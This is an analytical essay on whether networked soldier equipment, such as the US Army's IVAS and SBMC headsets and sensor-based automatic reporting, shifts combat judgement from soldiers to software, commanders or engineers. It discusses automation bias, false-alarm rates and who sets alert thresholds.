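# Do networked soldier systems shift operational judgement from the human to the system?

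## What networked soldier systems do, and what counts as a shift in judgement

A networked soldier system is equipment that a soldier on foot wears or carries to connect to a shared data network. Most systems combine sensors, a radio, a small computer and a display, and some also connect to the soldier's rifle sight. The simplest show friendly positions on a map. Newer designs add software that picks out people and vehicles in camera images, warns of threats, generates and sends reports automatically and, in some proposals, suggests what to do next.

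Armies buy networked soldier systems to improve decisions in combat, and the debate is about who then makes those decisions. Operational judgement means deciding in combat what the situation is, what matters in it and what to do, including whether to use force. Riflemen, squad leaders and commanders further back have always shared that work. New equipment could leave the division of work unchanged, move part of it to software, or move part of it to another person, such as a company commander watching the same picture or the engineer who set an alert threshold months earlier.

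### From a shared map to a headset

The US Army has worked on networked soldier systems since the early 1990s. Its first attempt, Land Warrior, ran for 15 years and cost $500 million, according to Defense One's *Building smarter soldier sensor systems*. The Army cancelled it in 2007 because of cost and competing priorities, and the 16-pound kit was also too heavy for already overloaded infantry. One battalion still used it in Iraq that year. Its leaders could see where their troops and vehicles were, and soldiers moving through a town saw digital "chemical lights", on-screen versions of the glow sticks that infantry leave to show that a building is clear or holds a hazard. Marcus Griffith, a company first sergeant on that deployment, called this awareness "invaluable". Each light stood for something another soldier had found out, so the network was relaying human judgements.

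The programme that followed became Nett Warrior, which the Army planned to field from fiscal 2013. The Army's 2012 description, *Nett Warrior*, describes it as a digital map for leaders, linked by radio to other leaders and to higher headquarters, that receives soldiers' positions from their own radios. Automatically sharing friendly positions on a common map is called blue-force tracking. It already automated a small part of reporting, because soldiers no longer had to report where they were and had less control over who knew.

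The Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), begun in 2018, showed the soldier far more information. Microsoft held the contract, worth up to $22 billion over ten years, and based the headset on its commercial HoloLens. DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, an entry in the annual report of the Pentagon's operational test office, lists a see-through display, a body-worn computer, a data radio, thermal and low-light sensors and map software. A short-range wireless link also sent the view from the rifle's sight to the display. In its documents, the Army promised a device that "improves Soldier sensing, decision making, target acquisition, and target engagement", as reported in the Congressional Research Service's *Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)/Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC)* (2026).

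None of it reached the field. The Army bought 5,000 headsets in each of two versions, and users reported headaches, eyestrain and nausea. GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, reported in *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) that the programme, estimated at $1.8 billion, produced no operational capability in three attempts and that nearly 10,000 units are going into storage. GAO added in its annual review of weapon programmes a month later that users found the product less useful than the equipment they already had.

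The Army replaced IVAS with Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC), which was still a prototyping effort in late 2026. Three firms are building hardware for it. Anduril, a defence technology company, has a $159 million contract, and Rivet, a start-up that makes ruggedised smart glasses, has a $195 million one. Defense Daily's *Army Taps Elbit America To Join SBMC Development Effort* reported that Elbit Systems of America joined later and planned to deliver and test its prototypes during 2026. Terrill (2026), who interviewed Rivet's chief executive, Dave Marra, for *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses*, reported that the company had delivered its first 70 prototypes by October.

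Calling Anduril's headsets "delivered" overstates their progress. The 75th Ranger Regiment tried its first ones around the start of August 2026, but the company still owns them. DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army's Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026) gives the formal deliverable as 170 prototypes of a redesigned model, with testing due in early 2027 and a production award possible in fiscal 2028. In mid-August Anduril was waiting for the Army's permission to release the Rangers' comments, so the trial has not yet added to the public evidence on how the headset affects decisions. Montanaro's Army photo caption, *Soldier Borne Mission Command Surrogate System C1M1 2025* (2025), records that soldiers of the 10th Mountain Division had used a stand-in system in Louisiana a year earlier to send messages and to plan and carry out missions with 3D maps in their displays. Those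 functions are much closer to Nett Warrior's than to those of a system that picks targets.

The makers promise much more. Anduril's EagleEye, a family of helmets and displays that builds on its SBMC work, is supposed to merge data from sensors across the battlefield and detect threats the wearer cannot see. It would also warn of hidden dangers by sound and by radio-frequency detection, and let the wearer fly drones or request artillery. The company's founder, Palmer Luckey, quoted in the trade publication Army Technology, describes it as "a new teammate" for service members rather than a tool. Marra envisions a soldier who commands an AI agent, which in turn commands the robots and drones. These are statements of intent by people with a product to sell, but they matter here because they describe software that recommends and directs, whereas Land Warrior only displayed information.

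The network behind the headset is further along. Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the Army's replacement for its separate command systems, gives every level from soldier to corps access to shared data and AI applications. After a large exercise in California in July 2026, the Army declared it "ready to scale". Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, whose division had been testing it, called it "functional but not optimized", according to Army Times' *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale*. DefenseScoop reporters who spent four days at the exercise found that troops at the tactical level generally considered live location tracking and certain AI applications useful. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) puts faster decision-making by commanders first among the benefits, so the soldier's headset is also part of a system that serves people well behind the soldier.

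France's FÉLIN and Singapore's Advanced Combat Man System, both older than SBMC, also connect infantry by radio and computer.

### Four stages of automation

A networked soldier system can have a different level of automation for each kind of work it does. An older scheme ranked machines on a single scale of ten levels, which can suggest that every step up in automation removes a step of human control. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divided that scale into four stages of work: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Each stage has its own scale from fully manual to fully automatic, so a designer can set one high and another low.

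| Stage | A function of a soldier system | What a person would do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Thermal cameras and position-reporting radios collect data | Look, listen, give a location by voice |
| Analysing it | Aided target recognition labels a shape as a person or a vehicle | Work out what the shape is |
| Choosing an action | Software ranks possible responses and displays one first | Weigh the options |
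| Carrying it out | The system transmits a report, or a rifle sight times the shot | Speak on the radio, fire the weapon |

Aided target recognition is software that detects or classifies possible targets in sensor images and shows them to a human. However good it becomes, it stays at the second stage because it proposes no action. Proactive reporting, in which the system sends a report or alert without a soldier writing, approving or requesting it, involves three stages. Software infers from sensor data what the unit is doing or facing (context sensing, at the second stage), a rule determines whether the event deserves a report and who should get it (the third stage), and the system sends the report (the fourth stage). The third-stage choice can be one that a squad leader used to make, even though reporting looks clerical.

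Parasuraman and his co-authors also held that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A target-marking display takes over the searching, but the soldier now has to check its marks, which takes different skills and can go wrong in different ways. But their model describes a human and a machine dividing tasks between them. A networked headset always involves other people, and the model has no stage for a decision that moves from the soldier to a commander ten kilometres away.

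### Four ways judgement can shift

Judgement shifts most plainly when software selects the target, route or response, and the human either has no part in the selection or approves it without weighing it. If a squad leader accepts every recommendation within a second, for example, the software is making the choice, whatever the procedure requires.

Judgement can also shift earlier, when the system determines what the soldier notices. He cannot weigh a threat he has not seen, and under fire he notices what draws his eye. Outlining one figure on the display and not another therefore partly determines what he treats as important before he decides what to do. The size of this effect depends on the design. Anduril's Quay Barnett told DefenseScoop that a quick release of the control clears the overlays and returns the wearer to the natural field of view. This lets the soldier look at the scene without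 the overlays, provided he suspects that he needs to.

A system can leave every choice to the soldier and still set how long the soldier has to make it, by issuing alerts faster than anyone can check them or by showing an opportunity that is about to close. Speed is a large part of what armies want from the equipment, and in a firefight it may save lives. But a soldier who needs ten seconds to work out that a mark is wrong, and has only three, exercises little judgement over it.

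Finally, the decision can pass to another person rather than to a machine. A company commander who sees the patrol's position, video feed and contact report at the same moment as the patrol leader can give orders that only the patrol leader could have given before. The people who configure the software also share in the decision, though less visibly. When they set the confidence level at which the software marks a shape as a threat, they make a judgement in advance for every patrol that carries the equipment.

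It is reasonable to say that judgement has shifted to the system if a different output would have changed the decision while the facts on the ground stayed the same, and the soldier lacked the time, information or authority to decide otherwise. Influence alone should not count as a shift, because even binoculars influence a soldier's decisions. The comparison should be with a rifleman already constrained by rules of engagement, fire commands and the squad leader's plan, since no rifleman decides everything alone.

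The fact that a human presses the trigger therefore doesn't settle whether judgement has shifted. It shows who performed the last step, but not who identified the target, who or what left the alternatives out of view, or who set the time available to decide. The Congressional Research Service warns that an adversary who gained control of SBMC could cause it to misidentify people, possibly resulting in friendly or civilian deaths. In that scenario, a soldier would still fire every round, but based on an identification supplied by the enemy.

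Whether the last step is manual or automatic does not reliably show how much judgement the soldier has kept, since a soldier can carry out that step by hand after judging very little. A soldier who has watched a man raise a rifle, judged him hostile and decided to shoot has done nearly all of the judging, even if a mechanism in the sight then times the shot.

### A patrol under fire

Suppose a squad of nine is walking down a village street when shots come from ahead. Microphones and motion sensors in the soldiers' equipment register the noise and the scramble for cover, and software infers that the squad is in contact with an enemy. It sends a contact report with the squad's location to the platoon leader and the company command post. A camera detects a figure on a rooftop, and the display draws a box around it. The system then suggests, in a line of text, that the squad suppress the rooftop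 from its present position and send a drone to look behind the building. The figure may be the gunman, or a resident who went up to see what was happening.

The example combines functions that exist separately or that manufacturers have announced. The US Army has not fielded a headset that performs all of them.

| Decision | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Is the squad under attack? | The soldiers who hear the shots, then the squad leader | The same people, alongside software applying a threshold that someone else set |
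| Who should know, and when? | The squad leader, who makes a radio call | Software, following reporting rules fixed beforehand |
| Where should the soldiers look first? | Each soldier, or the leader by shouting a direction | Each soldier, with the box drawing attention to the rooftop |
| Is the figure an enemy? | The soldier with the best view, often with the leader | Formally the same people, but the software's mark reaches them first |
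| What should the squad do? | The squad leader, within the platoon's orders | The squad leader, who can accept, change or reject the proposal, or a commander who has the same data and steps in |
| Does anyone fire, and when? | The soldier, on the leader's command or under the rules of engagement | The soldier, perhaps with less time and with the earlier answers already on the display |

The report is the only item in the table that the squad plainly no longer controls. In every other row a human still formally makes the decision, but the equipment changes what information reaches that human, in what order, and how much time they have to decide. The fourth row, combat identification, is the one where an error can kill the wrong person. It means telling friend, enemy and neutral apart before firing, and a box around a figure does not by itself establish which of the three the figure is. The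 software may have detected only a human shape. A soldier who has just come under fire may read the box as "enemy", an identification that results from the display and the soldier's interpretation together, and that the software's designers did not intend and the soldier was not trained to make.

The table also leaves out what the squad gains. Without the system, the platoon leader might learn of the attack a minute later, and perhaps nobody would spot the figure. A squad leader who is trying to survive could be better off giving up some control over who is told and when, so judgement can shift to the system without the shift being harmful.

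### Trust, reliance and the errors they produce

What happens in most of those rows depends on how people treat the machine's output. Trust is what a user believes about a system, and reliance is whether the user acts on its output. The two often go together, but not always. A squad leader who doubts the rooftop mark may still act on it because there is no time to check, and one who thinks highly of the software may ignore the mark because he is watching the street himself. So a questionnaire that measures trust does not show whether soldiers will act on the system's output.

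Automation bias is relying on a system more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead to an error of commission, in which the user acts on a wrong cue, as when the squad fires at a resident because the display had drawn a box around him. It can also lead to an error of omission, in which the user fails to act because no cue came. For example, nobody looks at the window where the real gunman stands because the display hasn't marked it. Omissions are harder to find afterwards because the record contains no alert that anyone followed.

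Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a system's advice even when it is right or more reliable than the alternative. If the software wrongly marked a goatherd as a threat yesterday, the squad leader may dismiss its correct mark on a gunman on a roof today and lose a soldier. Such a squad has formally kept its judgement but used it badly, so evidence that soldiers overrule their equipment is not automatically reassuring.

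Calibration is the match between how far a user relies on a system and how reliable it is. The overall rate at which a user follows the system can be misleading. If a system marks 100 rooftops and 80 of the marks are correct, a soldier who follows 80 marks looks well calibrated. But those 80 could include all 20 wrong marks and only 60 of the right ones. He would then make as many mistakes as a soldier who followed every mark, with 20 fewer correct identifications. To rely on the system well, a soldier has to tell wrong marks from right ones, which he can do only with some evidence that the software did not supply. How much accuracy is enough also depends on the act, since a mark with an 80% chance of being right is an excellent reason to look at a rooftop but a poor reason to shoot at it.

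The soldier who has to make these distinctions is usually tired. The National Research Council's *Making the Soldier Decisive on Future Battlefields* (2013) warned that the mental abilities needed to exploit networked equipment are the ones most vulnerable to sleep loss, dehydration and a high pace of operations. Cognitive performance can fall by as much as 1 percent for each hour since a person last rested, and judgement and analytical reasoning decline first. Returning combat veterans recalled averaging four hours of sleep a night in their busiest periods. The council also found no correlation between how alert sleep-deprived people said they were and how well they performed. These findings are a reason to give soldiers help from software, and an equally strong reason to avoid designs that are safe only if an exhausted squad leader notices when the software is wrong.

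## How the systems sense what soldiers are doing and report it

An automatic contact report begins as a stream of sensor readings. Software divides the stream into short segments, reduces each segment to a set of measurements and assigns it to one of a fixed list of categories. If the match is strong enough, the system sends a message. Engineers decide how each step works long before a patrol, and those decisions determine which events can produce a report.

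### From sensor reading to message

*A Machine Learning Approach to Automatic Fall Detection of Soldiers* (Soares, Venturini and colleagues, 2025) describes a casualty detector under development for the Brazilian Navy. It is meant to detect when a soldier falls and alert the command post, because treatment in the first ten minutes after an injury often saves lives. The researchers collected training data from 15 navy volunteers, who wore a smartwatch on each wrist and a smartphone in the chest pocket. The volunteers walked, ran, climbed stairs, crawled, dropped into firing positions and fell on purpose, with and without a replica rifle.

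The system uses accelerometers, which measure changes in speed, and gyroscopes, which measure rotation. The designers had to choose where on the body to put them, and the best-performing version used the chest. Their choice of motion sensors also limited what the system could detect. An accelerometer registers that a soldier hit the ground, but not whether anyone was shooting. Other systems use microphones, cameras or heart-rate sensors, which have gaps of their own. For example, a racing heart could come from an ambush or a steep climb.

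The software analyses the signal one stretch at a time, and each stretch is called a time window. Soares and colleagues chose five-second windows because the falls they recorded took about that long, and they started a new window every second. A fall that begins at second two fits completely only into the window from second two to second seven, so the system detects it at second seven. That delay hardly matters for a casualty report, but it would matter a great deal for a warning about incoming fire.

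Each five-second window from the phone contains about 1,025 readings for each direction of movement. Designers can give the software all of them or condense them into features, which are summary measurements that ought to separate one activity from another. A common one is the overall strength of the acceleration, whatever its direction:

R = √(aₓ² + aᵧ² + a_z²)

In the recordings, R typically jumped to between 70 and 130 when a body hit the ground and settled near 10 once it lay still. The formula discards direction, but the best version of the detector kept the three directions separate. The designers also cut the seconds after the impact from the training examples. The software therefore learned to recognise a body hitting the ground but not one lying still, although a medic would probably care more about whether the soldier got up again.

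A classifier, here a small neural network, then assigns the window to one of two categories, "fall" or "not a fall". The full design adds another model to tell a collapse caused by blood loss apart from a deliberate drop, but Soares and colleagues tested only the fall detector. The list of categories may be the most consequential choice in the chain, because the system cannot report an event that has no category. A soldier who is hit while lying prone does not fall, so this detector would send nothing.

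The same limit applies to longer lists. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, invited proposals for ASSIST, a programme to turn data from soldier-worn sensors into reports, in its *BAA 04-38 Proposer Information Pamphlet (PIP)* (2004). The pamphlet suggested that software might recognise walking, running, talking to other soldiers, interacting with civilians, firing weapons and hearing shots. The list does not include a street suddenly emptying, which an experienced squad leader might treat as the best warning of the day.

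The classifier usually outputs a number for how strongly the window resembles a category, and a threshold turns that number into a yes or a no. Soares and colleagues let an automatic search choose the threshold along with the network's other settings. Such a search looks for the value that best sorts the recorded examples, regardless of how many rescue teams a company has or how dangerous it would be to send one.

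Most designs send the category and keep the raw data on the soldier. Rednic (2012), working on equipment for bomb-disposal operators, cut the number of transmissions by 98.5% by sending posture events instead of a continuous stream. This saves battery power and radio capacity, but a commander who reads "fall" cannot check the signal and notice that it resembles someone jumping off a wall.

Designers sometimes make a system ignore a whole class of events. QinetiQ advertises that its shoulder-worn gunshot detector does not respond to nearby friendly fire. According to The Firearm Blog's *Lend me your EARS*, the detector does this by ignoring shots from within 50 metres, so that a unit's own shooting does not swamp the user with alerts. If that is right, the rule makes sense in open country, but in house-to-house fighting the detector would also ignore an enemy firing from across the street.

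### How accurate the sensing is

ASSIST produced some of the most useful evidence because DARPA had an outside body, the US government's measurement laboratory, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), test the prototypes. Schlenoff's *Applying the System Component and Operationally Relevant Evaluation (SCORE) Framework* describes how the sound-recognition runs became more difficult. In the early runs the wearer stood still with little background noise. In later ones the wearer moved among overlapping sounds, and the last two took place partly indoors. In another test, soldiers moved through buildings and streets with 101 surveyed points, 42 of them indoors, to check whether the software could identify their location and whether they were running, climbing stairs or lying down.

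One ASSIST prototype, the Soldier Assist System, recognised activity from six accelerometers worn on the body. On recordings from Georgia Tech and the Army's Aberdeen Proving Ground, it was 78.7% accurate for events and 70.3% for frames. An event is a whole episode, such as climbing a staircase, and a frame is a brief slice of the recording. Software that detects the climb three seconds late can identify the event correctly but still mislabel many frames.

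In a reporting system, the boundaries of events matter as much as their labels. Ward, Lukowicz and Gellersen (2011) showed in *Performance metrics for activity recognition* that standard scores do not capture common faults in continuous recognition, such as splitting one event into several, merging separate events or placing an event at the wrong time. If the software split one firefight into three, a command post could receive three contact reports and think that three squads were fighting.

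Both of the prototype's scores rose to 90.3% when its developers counted only the activities it was built to recognise. Soldiers on a real patrol spend much of their time doing other things, such as adjusting a strap, leaning on a wall or helping someone over a fence. The software often mislabels these as the nearest listed activity, and the 90.3% figure leaves out all of those errors. That figure is a fair measure of how well the system tells its listed activities apart, but the lower scores are closer to the accuracy that anyone relying on it all day would get.

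Later work moved the sensors from the body to the rifle. Tweedell's *Human Agent Interactions for Intelligent Weapons Systems* describes an Army Research Laboratory system that sorts a soldier's actions into six categories: raising the weapon, aiming steadily, switching between targets, tracking a moving target, firing, and none of the above. It classified actions as they happened, with 95% accuracy. Including "none of the above" is an improvement on forcing every movement into a named action. But the soldiers were performing set aiming tasks against silhouette targets, which left little room for the unusual movements that lowered the ASSIST scores. The result is good evidence that a rifle's motion shows what its user is doing with it, but weaker evidence of how accurate the system would be on patrol.

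The laboratory wanted to learn from what soldiers already do, without giving them extra weight to carry or more to pay attention to. Tweedell also suggests collecting data on the behaviour of whole squads and passing it to decision-making software, so that higher levels of command understand more. A soldier who raised a rifle would then inform a headquarters without intending to. The slides present this as a possible use, and only limited cues of this kind were in use when Tweedell wrote them.

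*Weapon Activity Recognition* (Hecker, 2025), from West Point, the US Army's officer academy, proposes something similar for training. Small accelerometer modules on machine guns would recognise firing, loading, clearing the weapon and changing the barrel. The modules would "only transmit the analyzed activity", giving commanders live information on their soldiers' safety and proficiency. One of Hecker's research questions is whether software can distinguish the gun carrying the module from another gun firing about four feet away, and a contact report would depend on the answer. The results are preliminary. The model never confused clearing a machine gun with anything else, but Hecker thinks this may be because it was the only weapon activity in the data.

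Accuracy also depends on whose movements the software was trained on. In a civilian experiment reported in *Real-Time Recognition of Physical Activities and Their Intensities*, 21 people performed 30 gym activities wearing five accelerometers and a heart monitor. The software identified the activity correctly 94.6% of the time when it had been trained on the same person, and 56.3% of the time when it had not. An army would have to record every soldier's movements beforehand or accept worse results for new arrivals. The problem seems milder with fewer, broader categories. Wyss and Mäder (2010), in *Recognition of Military-Specific Physical Activities With Body-Fixed Sensors*, distinguished six activities, including marching with a load and digging, with 87.5% accuracy in the laboratory and 85.5% during ordinary military routine.

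Gunfire is easier to recognise than most human behaviour because it makes distinctive sounds. A supersonic bullet produces a cone-shaped shockwave, and the muzzle produces a separate blast. In *Shooter Localization and Weapon Classification with Soldier-Wearable Networked Sensors*, Volgyesi, Balogh and colleagues put four microphones on a helmet and measured when each sound reached each microphone. The differences in arrival time give a direction for each sound, and combining the two directions gives the shooter's position. Helmets also shared their measurements by radio, which made the estimates much better. In an independent test at Aberdeen, the system found the bullet's path to within about one degree and the calibre in over 95% of shots. It identified the weapon almost every time for four of the six guns. These results are impressive, but the sound of a rifle doesn't establish which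 side the shooter is on.

CAPSARII, a project that receives money from the European Defence Fund, is developing sensor clothing to detect fatigue and stress in pilots and infantry. *The CAPSARII Approach to Cyber-Secure Wearable, Ultra-Low-Power Networked Sensors* (Bozzi, Celidonio and colleagues, 2026) describes two successive inferences, in which software extracts a parameter, such as pulse rate, from the raw waveform and then infers a state, such as fatigue, from the parameters. A medic could check the pulse measurement by hand, but calling someone fatigued is an interpretation that requires somebody to decide where fatigue begins.

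The project's published accuracy figures come from a preliminary test. Bozzi, Celidonio and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber-Secure Wearable, Ultra-Low-Power Networked Sensors for Soldier Health Monitoring*, used public wristband data, usable for 33 subjects, who did subtraction exercises, argued against their own opinions and took other mentally stressful tests. The most accurate model separated stress from rest 90.1% of the time. About 90.5% of its stress labels were correct, and it found 93.5% of the stressful periods. Because the test compared stress only with rest, it does not show whether the model could distinguish a frightened soldier from one carrying a heavy pack uphill. Bozzi and colleagues list missing validation standards for sensor quality among the remaining gaps.

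### Live reports and later ones

ASSIST produced most of its output after the mission. Schlenoff (2021) explains in *Performance Evaluation of DARPA's Advanced Soldier Sensor Information Systems and Technology (ASSIST)* that sensors recorded continuously and that software indexed the recording once the soldiers were back. The software built an electronic chronicle of the patrol, so soldiers did not have to report from memory alone. In the basic version that DARPA requested, the soldier edited the material before the system turned it into a report.

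DARPA wanted live reporting as well. Its 2004 call described software that would extract key observations during a mission and generate a contact report, a situation report or a SALUTE report for the operations centre. (SALUTE is a standard format covering an enemy's size, activity, location, unit, time and equipment.) *Lessons Learned in Evaluating DARPA Advanced Military Technologies* (Schlenoff, Weiss and Steves, 2010) gives the programme's purpose as supporting soldiers "during and following" operations. NIST's field tests included live picture sharing between soldiers and a staged ambush that tested whether the software could by itself generate reports of "significant actions", the military's term for notable incidents.

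The timing of a report affects who can catch a mistake in it. A soldier who reads the chronicle at base can point out that the "contact" at 14:10 was a car backfiring before anyone has acted on it. When the report goes out live, others may act on it before it is corrected, and the person best placed to correct it may be taking cover.

The US Army bought soldier-worn sensors in large numbers well before the current headsets. Osborn (2011), in *Army deploying 'Individual Gunshot Detector'*, reported that the Army was about to send the first of more than 13,000 shoulder-worn detectors to Afghanistan. Each had four small acoustic sensors and a screen that showed the wearer the distance and direction of incoming fire. Others learned of the shot only if the wearer told them. Brig. Gen. Peter Fuller, who ran the Army's soldier-equipment office, wanted to network the device with Land Warrior and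 Nett Warrior so that it could alert them too. A related detector for fixed sites can now connect this way. QinetiQ lists its output as including Cursor on Target, a message format for placing objects on shared maps, which works with Nett Warrior and with TAK, the US military's common map software.

Explosive hazards can also appear on the same map. Lafontaine (2026), in *Army researchers modernize breaching for ground platforms through AI-enabled explosive hazard detection*, describes an Army prototype that researchers demonstrated in Virginia in April 2026. They have mounted its sensors on a military vehicle, a robot dog and an eight-wheeled robot. An AI model detects and classifies explosive threats and posts them to TAK, where people in the vehicles and the command post see them at the same time. The Army expects this to replace hours of manual scanning. Lafontaine gives no accuracy figures,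 and the team still has to test the system in other climates and soils, so its error rate in a real minefield is unclear.

Some systems report at intervals, rather than live or afterwards. *GTRI helps develop wearable sensor system* (Akins) describes a heat-injury monitor from the Georgia Tech Research Institute. Troops place radio nodes about every quarter of a mile, and a distant display updates a soldier's vital signs only when the soldier passes a node.

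| System | What it reports | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASSIST chronicle | Indexed record of a patrol | After return | The soldiers, for their reports |
| Individual Gunshot Detector | Distance and direction of fire | Live | The wearer |
| ASSIST helmet microphones | Bullet path, shooter's range, calibre, weapon | Live | Soldiers with a linked handheld computer |
| Brazilian casualty detector | A fall | Live by design, seconds late | The command post |
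| Army Research Laboratory rifle sensors | Aiming and firing actions | Live classification; onward reporting proposed | Higher command, under the proposal |
| West Point weapon modules | Weapon activity in training | Live reporting planned | Commanders |
| CAPSARII | Stress, fatigue, surroundings | Live reporting planned | The soldier and authorised personnel |
| Georgia Tech heat monitor | Vital signs | As soldiers pass a node | A display elsewhere |
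| Army hazard detector | Explosive threats | Live in a prototype | Vehicle crews and the command post |

Only one live system in the table is known to have been issued to soldiers in large numbers, and it reports to its wearer. The systems that send a soldier's activity or condition to a commander are prototypes, trials or proposals. Blue-force tracking is further along, but reporting a soldier's position requires much less interpretation than reporting that the soldier is "in contact" or "exhausted".

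### Why an accurate detector can send mostly false reports

Enemy contact is rare, even in war, so a detector that checks every soldier every few seconds makes thousands of judgements about quiet moments for each one about a real event. Even a tiny error rate on the quiet moments therefore produces many false alarms. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem.

Suppose a platoon of 30 soldiers wears equipment that classifies what each of them is doing in every 10-second window, which makes 10,800 windows an hour. Suppose also that 20 of those windows contain real contact, and that the software detects 95% of them and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the others. The command post then receives about 19 true reports (0.95 × 20) and 11 false ones (0.001 × 10,780). More than a third of the reports are wrong, even though the false alarm rate is only 0.1%.

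With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the true reports stay at 19 and the false ones rise to about 108, so only about one report in seven is correct. The detector would still label 99% of all windows correctly, and its maker could truthfully advertise it as 99% accurate, but software that never reported anything would label 99.8% correctly. On a patrol that meets no enemy, as most do, every contact report is false at either false-alarm rate.

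Soares and colleagues cite an earlier smartwatch fall detector. On one dataset, it caught every fall and was 99% accurate overall, but only 37% of its alarms were correct.

Their own detector also caught every fall in the test and correctly dismissed 99.14% of the windows without one. The design classifies a new window every second, or 3,600 an hour for each soldier. If the remaining 0.86% carried over to continuous use, each soldier would trigger about 31 false alarms an hour, and a platoon of 30 would trigger more than 900. The true rate could be much lower. Standing and walking are probably easier to dismiss than the jumps and dives that the researchers included to make the test hard, overlapping windows would often repeat the same false alarm, and the planned model for sorting falls would remove some of the rest. The rate could also be higher, because the researchers selected the decisive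 five seconds of many movements for the classifier, which nobody would do on a patrol.

Designers can reduce false reports by requiring several windows in a row to agree, which delays the report. They can also require two soldiers' sensors to agree, on the reasoning that an ambush rarely affects only one person. That would probably work well for a squad moving together, but it would work badly for a scout 200 metres ahead, who is most likely to meet the enemy alone.

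### Whoever sets the threshold makes a tactical choice

Better sensors and more training data can reduce both false alarms and missed events. But once the equipment is built, moving the threshold can only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other. The table uses the same platoon, with 20 windows of real contact in the hour. The detection and false-alarm rates are again illustrative.

| Threshold | Real contact detected | False-alarm rate | True reports | Missed windows | False reports | Share of reports that are true |
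|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 1% | about 20 | about 0 | about 108 | 16% |
| Medium | 95% | 0.1% | 19 | 1 | about 11 | 64% |
| High | 75% | 0.01% | 15 | 5 | about 1 | 93% |

No row is right for every purpose. If a report only makes a watch officer glance at a map, 108 false ones may be tolerable, at least for an hour. If each report sends a helicopter or lines up artillery, the high threshold looks much safer, and the army accepts that the system will fail to detect some squads in trouble. For mines, a low threshold seems better, because a missed mine can kill a crew and a false one forces a detour. That changes once so many false mines cover the map that the column cannot move or its drivers stop believing the marks.

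Officers routinely weigh missed ambushes against false alarms. A platoon leader who tells a nervous sentry to report only what he is sure of is raising the threshold for a report. The leader knows the sentry, the ground and the mission, and can change the order during the night. An engineer who fixes the threshold in software makes the same trade-off without knowing any of these things, and may see the choice only as a way to get the best test score.

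In CAPSARII, software near the soldier makes a preliminary analysis and forwards only what it classes as relevant, so whoever defines relevance decides what a commander can learn. Bozzi and colleagues also note that too much radio signalling may give away a user's location. A low threshold for relevance could therefore expose a squad that is trying to hide, because every false alarm adds a transmission.

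Armies could let soldiers adjust these settings instead of leaving them to engineers. DARPA's 2004 call asked for tools that would let users teach, tune and correct the system, and for an explanation function that would show them why it had behaved as it did. A platoon leader could then choose a high threshold for a reconnaissance patrol and a low one for guarding a base. But if platoons used different thresholds, their reports would no longer mean the same thing. When neither of two platoons sends an alert, a company commander has much better reason to think that the one with the lower threshold is safe.

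## Three views on where judgement ends up

An engineer who sets an alert threshold months before a patrol helps determine whether a company commander hears of an ambush. Writers on military AI mostly accept that such choices matter, but they disagree about what happens to the soldier's judgement. Some hold that it stays with the soldier and becomes more important. Others think it passes gradually to the software while a human remains formally in charge. A third group expects it to move to other people, such as senior officers, small units or the staff who configure the equipment.

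The same example can support all three positions. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps has used the Maven Smart System, software that helps staff find targets in imagery and other data. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports that 20 people using it matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff in the Iraq War. The software may have taken over the drudgery and left the 20 free to think, it may now make thousands of small decisions that analysts used to make, or those decisions may now belong to the 20 and to whoever configured Maven. The staffing figures show how much work moved, but they don't separate judgement from the rest of that work.

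Most writers on the subject have in mind a headquarters, where an officer may have minutes or hours to question the system's recommendation. A squad leader under fire has only seconds, so their arguments may not apply there.

### Judgement stays with the human and matters more

The case for this view comes from economics. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more butter to put on it. Similarly, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, argue that machine learning has made prediction easy to produce, and that this raises the value of what goes with it, good data and clear judgement. They use "prediction" broadly, for any filling in of missing information, such as recognising a vehicle in a blurred image or forecasting where it will be tomorrow. In an earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement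 and action. They define judgement as "the specification of payoffs", which means deciding how good or bad each possible outcome would be.

A small calculation shows why prediction cannot replace judgement in this sense. Suppose software estimates a probability p that a man on a roof is a gunman. Let B be the good done by shooting a gunman and C the harm done by shooting a resident. On expected value alone, shooting is worthwhile only if pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which is the same as:

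p > C / (B + C)

If C equals B, the soldier should shoot when p is above 50%. If C is nine times B, p must be above 90%. The law of war also forbids some shots regardless of this calculation. Better sensors can improve the estimate of p, but they can't determine the ratio of C to B. If the software marks 100 figures a day instead of five, someone has to apply that ratio 100 times a day.

Goldfarb and Lindsay also appeal to history. Engines and modern guns took over much of the work of moving and firing, and digital networks much of the work of collecting information, but each change created more work for people elsewhere. Guided weapons, for example, let smaller forces do more, but armies then needed larger headquarters and better-educated staff to direct them. They expect full automation mainly where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in logistics, and these conditions are rare in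 combat. In an article from Georgia Tech, Lindsay says war calls for "human sense-making" in confusing and frightening situations.

Armies and manufacturers also argue that people can attend to only a few things at once, so a machine that sorts the information should leave them more time to decide what to do about it. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes the hope that users will hand over technical detail and spend more time on matters such as compliance with the law of war, though only "in a perfect world". In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, Pfaff (2026) expects the human's role to shift from assembling the picture to interpreting it, judging risks and choosing how to act. At squad level, Terrill reports that Rivet's glasses started as a way to give infantrymen information for targeting and navigation.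 A squad leader who doesn't have to work out where his second team is has more time to decide whether to assault.

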